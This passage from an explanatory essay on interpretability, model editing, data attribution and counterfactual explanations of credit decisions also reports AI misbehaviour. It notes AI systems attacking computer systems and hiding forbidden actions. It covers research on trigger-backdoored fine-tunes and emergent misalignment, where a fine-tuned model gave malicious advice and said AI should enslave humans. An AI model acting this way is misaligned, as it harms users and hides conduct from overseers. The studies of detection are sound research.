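A complete mechanistic account of a network would let someone predict the effect of any of these interventions by following how its parts work together. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey gives urgent practical reasons for the Anthropic team's shift away from this goal. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may learn less about them from reading what they write. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

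These decisions suggest that nobody should expect a complete account of a leading model soon, though one may still be possible, and that safety decisions will have to rely on partial accounts. Some questions don't need a complete account. For example, an investigator can test whether a model would still have attacked a system if a certain line had been missing from its instructions, without understanding the rest of the network. But a partial account gives little assurance about situations nobody has thought to test, because a part outside the known circuit may matter there.

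Cammarata is more hopeful. He argues that researchers gave up too early on studying neurons directly because some of the first networks they examined were unusually messy. In the last layer of one early image classifier, almost no neurons seemed interpretable. After later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If he is right, researchers may already have suitable units for a complete account. They could test this by giving people descriptions of the neurons, switching off random sets of them as Shah and colleagues did, and measuring how well people predict the output.

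## Predicting the effect of edited weights and different training data

An ablation lasts for one run, but an edit to the weights affects how the model processes every later input. Someone who correctly predicts what the edit will do to one answer may still be wrong about thousands of others. The effects of changing the training data are even harder to predict, because those changes alter the weights only through the whole course of training.

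### The smallest change that works

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik suggested in 2002 that understanding a system means being able to fix it. Gurushankar and Grover (2021) turned this into a formal definition in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*. An investigator gets a complete description of a network of nodes, each computing something from the signals it receives. To have reverse-engineered the network, she must write a program that takes a desired behaviour and returns the smallest set of changes that would produce it, or reports that no set below a given size would. Each change alters what one node computes at one time step, though the idea applies equally well to lasting changes.

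The program must also fit into a limited amount of memory, which rules out storing a list of every possible set of changes and its result. In one example, a message travels along the diagonal of a square grid of nodes, and the goal is to deliver it to a node off the diagonal. The node in row 7 and column 4 is three steps from the diagonal, so three changes are enough. A program that uses this distance needs little more memory than it takes to write down the row and column, however large the grid.

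Under the counterfactual criterion, the task is to predict the effect of a given change. Gurushankar and Grover instead look for the smallest change that would have a given effect. Someone who could predict the effect of every change could find the smallest one by checking them all, but there are usually far too many to check.

Finding the smallest change can also require more precise knowledge than people have. Neuroscientists know many of the brain regions that respond to rewards, and they often know whether a region strengthens or weakens the response. Suppose one group of cells strengthens a signal, another weakens it, and two later regions receive the result. If both regions receive the difference between the two groups, one change may be enough to get the desired signal. If one region receives the difference and the other receives the ratio, it may take two changes. A researcher who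 knows only the direction of each effect can't tell which case is true.

Gurushankar and Grover proved that no program can solve the problem for every network whose nodes can take infinitely many values. The proof does not cover networks on real computers, which store numbers with limited digits, but the search could still take impossibly long.

They saw no natural reason to look for minimal changes in artificial networks. Each change to a brain may require surgery, whereas a developer can change a million weights as easily as one. What developers usually care about is the effect on everything else. Three different changes to a single weight would each get the lender's refused applicant exactly to zero, and so approved:

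| Change | Income 30, one missed payment | Income 20, none missed | Income 40, two missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Constant raised from −1 to −0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Penalty cut from 0.5 to 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Income weight raised from 0.04 to 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any of the three equally small changes will work if the lender only wants this applicant approved, but at most one will work if the lender also specifies what should happen to the other two applicants.

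### How to edit a fact

Language models contain facts that are wrong or out of date, and retraining a model to correct a few of them is expensive. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a way to change one fact directly in the weights. Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block processes each position separately. The researchers first looked for the parts that matter most when the model recalls a fact, using a procedure called causal tracing:

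1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all the activations. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its original value, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring the output of the feed-forward blocks brought back at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers store facts about a subject.

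Their editing method, ROME, treats a table of weights W in one of these blocks as a memory. When the block receives an input k, which identifies the subject, W turns it into an output Wk, which carries facts about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs two lists of numbers. The first, k*, is the average input that W receives at the end of "Space Needle" in various texts. The other, v*, is an output that would make the model answer "Paris". ROME finds it by a search that also tries to preserve what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". It then replaces W with

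Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C summarises the inputs that W normally receives, as estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new table by k* gives exactly v*, so the block produces the "Paris" output for the Space Needle. For any other input k, the output changes by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. The formula is designed to keep this number small for ordinary inputs, so that the model's other memories change as little as possible.

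ROME made GPT-2 XL give the desired answer in 99.8% of cases in a standard test with 10,000 facts. But its edits work in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for a landmark in Seattle.

Many later methods also use causal tracing, either to choose which layer to edit or to justify always editing the same one, as *EngramEdit* (2026) describes.

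### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, one would expect edits to work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at nine layers with the success of an edit to the same layer. They measured success by

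rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the probability that the model gives the new, false answer. This has the same form as the normalised gain in simulation tests. An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.75.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most layers it was close to zero. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME could overwrite them by editing layer 6. Nearly all edits at layer 6 succeeded, with an average score of 99%, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also found no useful relationship when they tried other measures of success, another dataset, another model and other editing methods.

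The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. So a person who knew only how well edits usually work at each layer could predict a new edit's success about as well as someone who had also traced the fact.

Hase and colleagues then tried tasks that should depend more on location, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggest this is because information about a fact builds up over many layers, and an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They tested only short English prompts and models with at most 6 billion weights, so their findings may not apply to other kinds of knowledge or to larger models.

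If an edit can work in many places, its success in one place is poor evidence that the model stores anything there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed this for truthfulness in a 7-billion-weight model with 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick out 16 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, and made the model more truthful by adding a fixed direction to those heads' activations. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this simple edit worked much better on the chosen heads than on random ones.

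They then used training to search for the best possible edit to a given set of heads. With these better edits, editing 16 random heads often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five of the edits were as effective as fine-tuning the whole model, and none of those five heads had looked promising in the probe results.

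Location may matter more in a network designed to have separate memories. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes one in which a single memory site carries 93% to 98% of the weight when the network reads a fact. Changing the wrong site leaves the fact intact. The network uses the same site when the fact is one step in a longer question, so someone who has found the site can reasonably expect an edit there to change the answers to those questions too.

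A correct map of a network can also go out of date. Some developers fine-tune only the parts that matter for a task and freeze the rest to protect the model's other abilities. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models without freezing anything and repeatedly mapped the circuits for several tasks. The important attention parts changed considerably during training, while the feed-forward parts were fairly stable. Many of the important parts changed even for a task on which the model already had over 85% accuracy. A developer who relies on the original map may therefore freeze parts that the model would have come to use. The researchers suspect that editing guided by such maps has looked successful largely because people have mostly edited facts, which depend on the more stable feed-forward parts.

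These results are compatible with the counterfactual criterion. Causal tracing correctly shows what happens when someone restores an activation during a noisy run. The mistake was to assume that it also shows what lasting edits would do. Hase and colleagues conclude that a better mechanistic understanding of a model may not always help people change it. By the criterion, someone who knew where a fact was stored but couldn't predict the effects of an edit would have only a partial understanding of the mechanism.

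### What else an edit changes

Ylikoski counts control of a thing as one sign of understanding it, and researchers who edit a model's weights can evidently control what it says about the Space Needle. But the counterfactual criterion also requires them to predict how the model will answer other questions after the edit. Researchers normally check paraphrases of the edited statement and facts about similar subjects. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) added the word "not" to the test prompts.

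In one example, an editor changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with anything except "English". The researchers also did the reverse, teaching the model that her language is not English and then asking what it is. They made 2,000 edits on each of four datasets with nine methods. The table shows the percentage of the time that Llama 3 8B produced the word specified in the edit, after edits with MEMIT, a successor of ROME that can change many facts at once.

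| Dataset | Edited and asked without "not" | "Not" only in the question | "Not" only in the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

The last two columns should be close to zero. Liu and colleagues infer that edits mostly link a name to a word, regardless of what the sentence says about them. Their description of this as a complete collapse on all four datasets is too strong, because the model rarely made the mistake with negated questions from Wiki-Counterfact. Some of the errors may also come from how the model handles "not" in general. But a different test also supports their inference. After MEMIT's edits on Multi-Counterfact, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the new answer 93.4% of the time but judged the same statement to be true only 37.3% of the time.

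Editing also works less well in more realistic conditions. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that success rates fell drastically when researchers made many edits in sequence and tested the model with ordinary question answering.

### Models that describe what changed

People often have a fine-tuned model without its fine-tuning data, or with too much data to read. They might still want to know what the fine-tuning did. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2026, first appeared in October 2025), Goel, Kim and colleagues define the task as answering any question about how a fine-tuned model differs from the original. This is close to the counterfactual criterion, although their experiments used just one fixed question for each kind of change.

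In the main experiment, each fine-tuned model had a hidden favourite topic, which it brought up only after a trigger. For example, one model talked about basketball whenever the user's message began with "Your SEP code is 432", and otherwise behaved normally. The method has three steps:

1. Make 4,760 small changes to the weights of the same model, each with a different hidden topic and a random three-digit code.
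2. Train one adapter, a small set of additional weights, on 4,660 of these. With the adapter added, each changed model should name its topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?"
3. Add the adapter to the other 100 changed models and ask them the same question.

The researchers trained a separate adapter to recover news headlines. They fine-tuned models on 100 invented stories about the same event, none of which contained the event's headline. A language model scored the adapter's answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the correct headline.

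| Adapter | Qwen3-4B: hidden topic | Qwen3-4B: headline | Gemma 3 4B: hidden topic | Gemma 3 4B: headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The adapters did very well on changes of the kind they had trained on. The topic adapter also found topics behind an unfamiliar trigger, an invisible character in the user's message, scoring about 4.6. A simpler method, which asked a model 20 ordinary questions without its original trigger and had another model guess the topic, scored only 1.38. But each adapter was almost useless for the other kind of change. Goel and colleagues blame the small size and narrow range of the training data, and hope more varied data would help.

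The method also failed to find the triggers. When the researchers trained adapters to report the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic, the adapters got none of 100 codes right for any of five models. The researchers suggest that finding a trigger may be harder in principle than finding the topic. Someone who reads a short program may see that it can print "yes", but not which password makes it do so.

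A similar tool for the lender's software might report that the software has a rule for approving people regardless of their score. But a loan officer couldn't predict which applications the rule would affect without knowing that it applies to an income of 31.4159.

### The effect of one training example

Nobody could tell from the lender's formula alone what the score would be if a past borrower had been left out of the training data. Influence functions, an idea from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the effect of leaving out a training example without refitting the model.

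At the end of training, the pulls of all the examples on the weights balance. If one example disappears, the weights shift until the remaining pulls balance again. The size of the shift depends on how hard the missing example was pulling, and on how steeply the total error rises as the weights move away from their best values. For an output f,

change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇ℓ lists how fast the missing example's error changes with each weight, and ∇f lists how fast the output changes. The Hessian H describes how the average error curves around the trained weights.

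Suppose a model has one weight, which is the amount it predicts every borrower will repay. Ten past borrowers repaid 10 on average, so the weight is 10. One of them repaid only 1. If the error is half the squared difference between the predicted and actual repayments, then ∇ℓ for this borrower is 10 − 1 = 9, while H and ∇f are both 1. The formula predicts that leaving this borrower out would raise the weight by 9/10 = 0.9. The weight would actually rise by 1, because the other nine borrowers repaid 99 in total, an average of 11.

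The approximation is less reliable for neural networks. Developers usually stop training before the gradients from the training examples cancel out, and the final weights depend on the path training took. The Hessian also has a row and a column for every weight, so for a billion weights it would have a billion billion entries. Researchers therefore have to approximate it.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, took a more direct route. They trained networks on many different subsets of the data and fitted a formula to the results. A datamodel predicts the output for one particular input from a list of which training examples were present:

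predicted output = b + (sum of the scores of all the training examples included)

For datamodels, researchers repeatedly trained a new network from scratch, each time on a random half of the training set. They then fitted a formula with a score for each training example, using a penalty that pushed the scores of unimportant examples to zero, and tested it on new random halves. Two of the researchers later adapted this method to predict the effects of switching off a network's parts. In that version, each run switched off a random set of parts instead of training a new network, and the scores were fitted in much the same way.

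For the main experiment, the researchers trained 300,000 networks on halves of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Each network took 17 seconds to train, and the researchers used the same networks for every test photograph. The output was again the score for the correct label minus the highest score for any other label. Because training involves random choices, they trained 100 networks on each new half and averaged their outputs. The correlation between these averages and the predictions was above 0.99.

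In a harder test, the researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 training images, chosen in several non-random ways, such as taking those most similar to the test photograph. Predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for a collection of satellite images. These correlations are high given that the formula had been fitted only to random subsets of a fixed size.

Datamodels also showed how much a prediction can depend on a few training examples. For about half of the test photographs, removing about 250 or fewer well-chosen training images would make networks misclassify the photograph on average. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough, whereas the best alternative method for choosing images needed more than 600. Changing labels had an even stronger effect. Mislabeling 35 training images was enough to reverse the prediction for half of the photographs.

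Like the scores for a network's parts, these scores apply to only one input and don't explain why a training image mattered, although the images with the highest scores often look like the test photograph. The scores also describe the average result of a training procedure, so they may be wrong about a particular network it produces.

### Cheaper and more accurate predictions

Researchers usually score these methods against real retraining. They train models on random subsets of the data and compare the outputs with the predicted ones. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. It is 1 if a method puts the retrained models in the right order and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one. Like the correlations for switched-off parts, it doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size.

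Training hundreds of thousands of large language models is impractical, so most methods try to estimate the effects from one or a few training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) does not assume that the pulls on the weights balance. It works backwards through every step of a training run to calculate how a small change in the importance of each example would have affected the final output. Its LDS was close to 1 when the researchers removed 1% of the data, while earlier methods often scored below 0.4.

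The predictions of how removing training examples would affect the model became less accurate when 20% of the examples were removed. The calculation finds how fast the output changes as examples gradually lose importance and assumes that this rate stays constant, which becomes less accurate for larger changes. Near-duplicate examples, for instance, can make up for one another's removal, just as backup units can in ablation tests.

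MAGIC also takes a lot of computation. It needs a separate pass back through the whole training run for each prediction, so explaining a thousand answers takes a thousand passes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) introduces SPELL, a method that estimates the effects for many predictions together with little computation.

### Repairing a model by removing data

In a comment on his post *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger proposed a test of whether developers understand their model. If testers find the model doing something wrong, its developers must fix the behaviour only by removing training data. He expected that developers could usually fix a failure by fine-tuning the model on examples of it, which doesn't require knowing where the behaviour came from. To fix it by removing data, they would have to know what the model had learned from each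 piece of data.

A commenter pointed out that a company that can barely afford to train its largest model once can't retrain it for a test. Hubinger agreed that the test was too expensive as stated, but thought someone could find a good approximation. He wasn't sure whether passing the test would be sufficient or necessary for the understanding he wanted.

The work on datamodels included a similar test on a small scale. For each of 300 test photographs, the researchers predicted which training images to remove to make networks misclassify it. They then retrained networks without those images, and the prediction was right in over 90% of cases. This suggests that researchers can pass the test for small networks. But passing may not show much insight, since the researchers succeeded by fitting scores to the outputs of 300,000 networks, which is much the kind of shortcut that Hubinger had criticised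 in prediction tests.

Failing to remove an unwanted behavior from a language model would not show a lack of understanding either. The model may have learned the behavior from millions of ordinary pages from which it also learned useful things. Its developers could know this and still be unable to remove the behavior without ruining the model.

### Effects that nobody thought to ask about

All these methods predict how a change affects an output that someone has chosen. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley and colleagues reported an effect that few people would have thought to look for. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the security holes. In conversations unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. On a small set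 of selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

Before publishing, the researchers showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. They found the real results very surprising. They knew how fine-tuning works and could presumably have predicted that the model would write more insecure code. By the counterfactual criterion, they understood that effect of the training data but not the effects that surprised them.

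In a further experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the broader misbehaviour did not appear. So the code alone did not determine the effect, which seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

Later in 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues tried to predict such effects in *Persona Vectors*. They instructed a model to show a trait, such as malice, flattery or making things up, and then to avoid it. The difference between its average activations in the two cases is the persona vector for that trait. To assess a training set, they measured how much further the responses in it lay in the direction of the vector than the model's own responses to the same prompts. The larger this difference, the more strongly the model tended to show the trait after fine-tuning.

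This forecast needs no training run, so a company could check the data before updating a deployed system. It can also identify individual examples that are likely to cause problems, including some that a language model used as a filter misses. However, the researchers tested it on two fairly small models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and someone has to choose the traits in advance. Malice was an obvious choice by then, because *Emergent Misalignment* had already shown that fine-tuning on insecure code could produce it.

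## Explaining automated decisions by what would have changed them

Most people affected by a model never see its weights or training data. Someone who is refused a loan wants to know why, whether she can challenge the decision, and how to get a different answer next time. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes counterfactual explanations to serve these three aims. In its example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused him a loan because he earns £30,000 a year, and would have offered him one if he had earned £45,000.

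In general, the explanation is that the model returned one score because certain inputs had certain values, and would have returned another if those inputs had been different and all the others had stayed the same. A lender can give this explanation without describing how its model works, which helps if the model is a trade secret or a network with millions of weights. Wachter and colleagues wanted organisations to provide such explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even when a person had also taken part.

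### Searching for the nearest change

Many changes would have got the refused applicant her loan, including an income of ten million. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for a changed input x′ that is as close as possible to the original input x and brings the model's output f(x′) to a target y′. They do this by finding the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalizes missing the target, and d is the distance between the two inputs. λ sets how much a miss matters compared with distance. The search starts with a low λ and raises it until the output is close enough to the target.

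To measure distance, they divide the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum of |x − x′| / MAD over all the inputs

MAD is the median absolute deviation. To calculate it for income, one finds how far each person's income is from the median income, and takes the median of those distances. Suppose it is 10 for income and 1 for missed payments. An income of 37.5 is then at a distance of 7.5/10 = 0.75 from the refused applicant, and having no missed payment is at a distance of 1. The income is the nearer change. With a target score of zero, the search gets there gradually:

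| λ | Income proposed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | −0.3 |
| 10 | 34.4 | −0.125 |
| 100 | 37.19 | −0.0125 |
| 1,000 | 37.47 | −0.00125 |

When λ is low, the penalty for any change outweighs its benefit, so the search proposes none. Even when λ is 1,000, the proposed income is slightly too low, and an applicant who earned exactly that amount would be refused again. The lender should check the result and round it up.

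The distance measure can affect the explanation as much as the model does. If incomes varied less, with a MAD of 5, the higher income would be at a distance of 1.5, and having no missed payment would become the nearest change, even though the applicant and the formula were the same. The search must also be limited to possible values. With the original MADs and no restriction to whole numbers, it would return 0.4 missed payments, at a distance of 0.6.

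Wachter and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. They searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With a simpler distance measure, the search returned fractions and negative numbers for race. When they allowed only the two values for race in the data, it raised one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. Dividing by the MAD solved the problem with grades, and the search then changed only exam scores and race. Adding up the changes without squaring them first also favours explanations that are easier to read because they change few inputs.

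For the two black students among the five examples, the nearest change included changing their race to white. This is good evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The explanations for the white students didn't involve changing race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that the absence of race from an explanation doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

The search works less well for photographs, because the smallest change that alters the label is often spread across many pixels and hardly visible to people. Researchers use essentially the same method to fool image classifiers.

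### How much one statement explains

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant only that she would have got the loan with an income of 37.5. If she knows that this is the lowest income that would have been enough, she can infer that 36 would not have been, and she will probably assume that 40 would. But she can't tell whether her missed payment mattered, or what income an applicant with two missed payments would need.

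Buijsman has argued that developers should replace such explanations with ones based on Woodward's account, in which an explanation needs a general rule connecting the inputs to the output. A single instance doesn't supply one. If applicants are also told that they would have been approved with no missed payments, they learn that both factors matter, but not that an income of 25 would then be enough. A better-chosen set of statements could come close to a rule. Applicants who learn that the required income is 25 with no missed payments, 37.5 with one and 50 with two will probably work out that each missed payment raises it by 12.5.

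Wachter and colleagues also recommend giving several explanations, because the person may be unable to make the nearest change. Their method can find a varied set by starting the search from different random points. A single explanation gives only a limited understanding of the model, partly by choice, because they were more concerned with helping people act than with conveying the model's logic.

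In 2023 the philosopher Sam Baron asked whether counterfactual explanations correctly identify the causes of a decision. He used Woodward's later definition, under which an input is a cause if some change to it would alter the output while the other inputs stay fixed. He concluded that such an explanation always identifies a genuine cause, because the inputs it changes make a difference, either singly or together. But it may not identify all the causes. The refused applicant who is told only about her income doesn't learn that her missed payment was also a cause, because altering the outcome that way would have taken a slightly larger change to her inputs.

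This matters most to people who want to challenge a decision. Baron imagines a bank that deliberately chooses a distance measure that puts every change of race farther away than any other change. Race would then never appear in the bank's explanations, even if it had decided the outcome. An honest lender could also hide race by accident, because some methods try to give useful advice by proposing only changes a person can make, which excludes race and age. An explanation that helps someone plan a new application can therefore be a poor guide to whether the earlier decision was lawful.

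Baron suggests adding a searchable list of all the inputs, and combinations of inputs, that were causes. This would help an applicant who suspects that race or age played a part. The list is weaker as a general explanation because his definition of a cause allows any change to an input, however extreme. An applicant with ten missed payments would have got the loan with an income of 150, so income would also be listed as a cause of her refusal, as it would for everyone the lender refuses.

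Baron's definition can also count an irrelevant input as part of a cause when several inputs change together. Suppose the lender's model took shoe size as an input but gave it a weight of zero. Changing income and shoe size together could still reverse the decision, so shoe size would be part of a cause. The nearest change that reverses the decision would never include shoe size, because the same change without it would always be nearer. Looking for the nearest change leaves out some causes, but it also excludes irrelevant inputs.

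### Changing the input and changing the world

The refused applicant may take "with an income of 37.5, you would have got the loan" as advice. Recourse is an action a person can take in the world to obtain a different decision later. Such actions often change more than one number on the application. Suppose the lender also rewards people for staying in a job:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.5 × missed payments + 0.05 × years in current job − 1.5

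An applicant with an income of 30, one missed payment and ten years in her job scores −0.3. She would have got the loan with an income of 37.5 and everything else the same. But if she moves to a new job that pays 37.5 and applies again, her years in her current job drop to zero and her score falls to 1.5 − 0.5 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5. To be approved straight after changing jobs, she would need an income of 50.

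The lender's statement was correct about the model, but it did not cover how income and time in a job are connected in her life. Working that out requires a causal model of the world, which Wachter and colleagues deliberately did without. They pointed out that people can use these explanations to check their data for mistakes. If the lender has recorded a missed payment that never happened, correcting the record changes only that input. They also thought it would be extremely hard for organisations to build accurate causal models and explain them to the public. These are good reasons not to require a causal model in every explanation, but they don't make it safe to present an explanation made without one as advice.

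People may also draw the wrong lessons about the world from a correct statement about a model. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. All of them considered nine factors, including having an advanced degree, owning an office plant and renting a penthouse. There were three groups:

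- A control group heard nothing about AI.
- A prediction group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- An explanation group also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse.

For each factor, participants rated how far they expected people with it to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of raising his salary. The explanation group gave significantly stronger recommendations than either of the other groups, but its expectations were not significantly higher than the prediction group's. The explanations therefore seem to have changed which factors people thought would raise a salary, not just which they thought were associated with a higher one. The exceptions were having a degree and working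 in a particular sector, which people recommended strongly even without an explanation.

A second experiment, with 271 people, found the same effect and tested a remedy. Some participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described these correlations rather than what causes higher salaries. With the note, the explanation group's recommendations were no longer significantly stronger than the prediction group's.

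The effect in the first experiment was small, and a recommendation is only indirect evidence of what someone believes about causes. The AI system was also invented, and it was unusual because changing any one of the nine factors would have been enough to change its prediction. Still, a short warning is easy to add and seems worth including.

Tom's system only predicts his salary, so renting a penthouse to raise the prediction would not raise his pay. A lender's model, however, determines who gets a loan. If renting a penthouse raised an applicant's score, she might well get the loan by renting one, though she would be no more likely to repay it.

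### Advice that retraining makes obsolete

An applicant who makes exactly the change the lender named may still be refused if the model has changed in the meantime. Suppose the lender refits its original formula to newer records, and the penalty for a missed payment rises from 0.5 to 0.52. Someone who has raised her income to 37.5 now scores 1.5 − 0.52 − 1 = −0.02, and the lender refuses her again. The nearest successful change always puts the applicant at the edge of approval, so a tiny shift in the model can lead to another refusal.

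In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens with neural networks. For each of six datasets, they trained a network and generated counterfactual explanations from it. They then trained 100 more networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights, and another 100 with one training example left out of each. The invalidation rate is how often these networks failed to give the outcome stated in the explanation.

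The table shows the rates for the three credit datasets. "Nearest" is a standard method that looks for a small change to few inputs. "Stable" is the result of adjusting the explanations from "Nearest" with Stable Neighbor Search, which Black and colleagues developed.

| Dataset | One example removed: nearest | One example removed: stable | New random seed: nearest | New random seed: stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
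| German credit | 41% | 0% | 56% | 7% |
| US home-equity credit | 30% | 0% | 43% | 0% |
| Taiwanese credit defaults | 30% | 0% | 78% | 4% |

On a medical dataset about seizures, another standard method had a failure rate of 94% for both kinds of retraining. These failures are striking because none of the new networks reflected a real change in the lender's policy or customers.

Recommending a bigger change than necessary can keep the advice valid after the model changes. An applicant with one missed payment and an income of 40 would still have been approved after the penalty rose, with a score of 0.08. Black and colleagues cite earlier work proving that, for linear models, bigger changes are on average less likely to fail after retraining. The result doesn't hold for neural networks, which can have several boundaries between approval and refusal. Black and colleagues proved that even in a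 network with one hidden layer, moving away from one boundary can bring an applicant closer to another. In their experiments, the size of the change accounted for at most 17% of the variation in invalidation rates, and for 6% or less on five of the six datasets.

Stable Neighbor Search starts from an ordinary counterfactual explanation and looks nearby for an input where the network is more confident of the desired outcome and its output changes more slowly, because retraining is less likely to move the boundary past such a point. The method greatly reduced invalidation, but it required people to make larger changes, about two to seven times as large as the nearest ones on the credit datasets in the table.

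A theorem supporting the method limits how much retraining the last layer can change the network's sensitivity to its inputs near a given point, but Black and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly limit the invalidation rate. They also did not test updates that involve thousands of new borrowers or a different architecture, as real updates may.

A lender could give a firmer guarantee without any mathematics by promising to approve anyone who makes the stated change within, say, a year. The lender would then bear the risk that its newer model rates some of these people as likely to default.

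### What the law requires

None of the main European and American rules on explaining automated decisions strictly requires an organisation to state what would have changed the outcome, but European data protection law now comes close. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

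In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation of a decision only in recital 71, part of its non-binding introduction. They read Article 15 as requiring a general overview of how a system works, and suggested that organisations could also provide counterfactual explanations.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked for an explanation, the credit agency gave her information that suggested her credit standing was very good. The court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result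 it reached.

The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the woman can understand which of her personal data it used. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. If the agency claims trade secrets, it must give the protected information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the woman may see.

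The court also said that the Austrian judges could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the woman how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The judgment therefore permits such counterfactual information but does not require it, and another clear explanation of the principles might do just as well.

One nearest change would probably not be enough either. An applicant told only "With an income of 37.5, you would have got the loan" would not learn that the lender used her payment record, and she is entitled to know which data it used. The court's wording about variation in the data fits a fuller account better, perhaps one that describes the effect of each important input. Since the main purpose of the right is to let people contest decisions, Baron's worry about missing causes applies here too.

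Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR provision, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can help an applicant whose loan officer relied on a score. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The organisation using the system must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The explanation could include what would have changed the outcome, but Article 86 doesn't require this.

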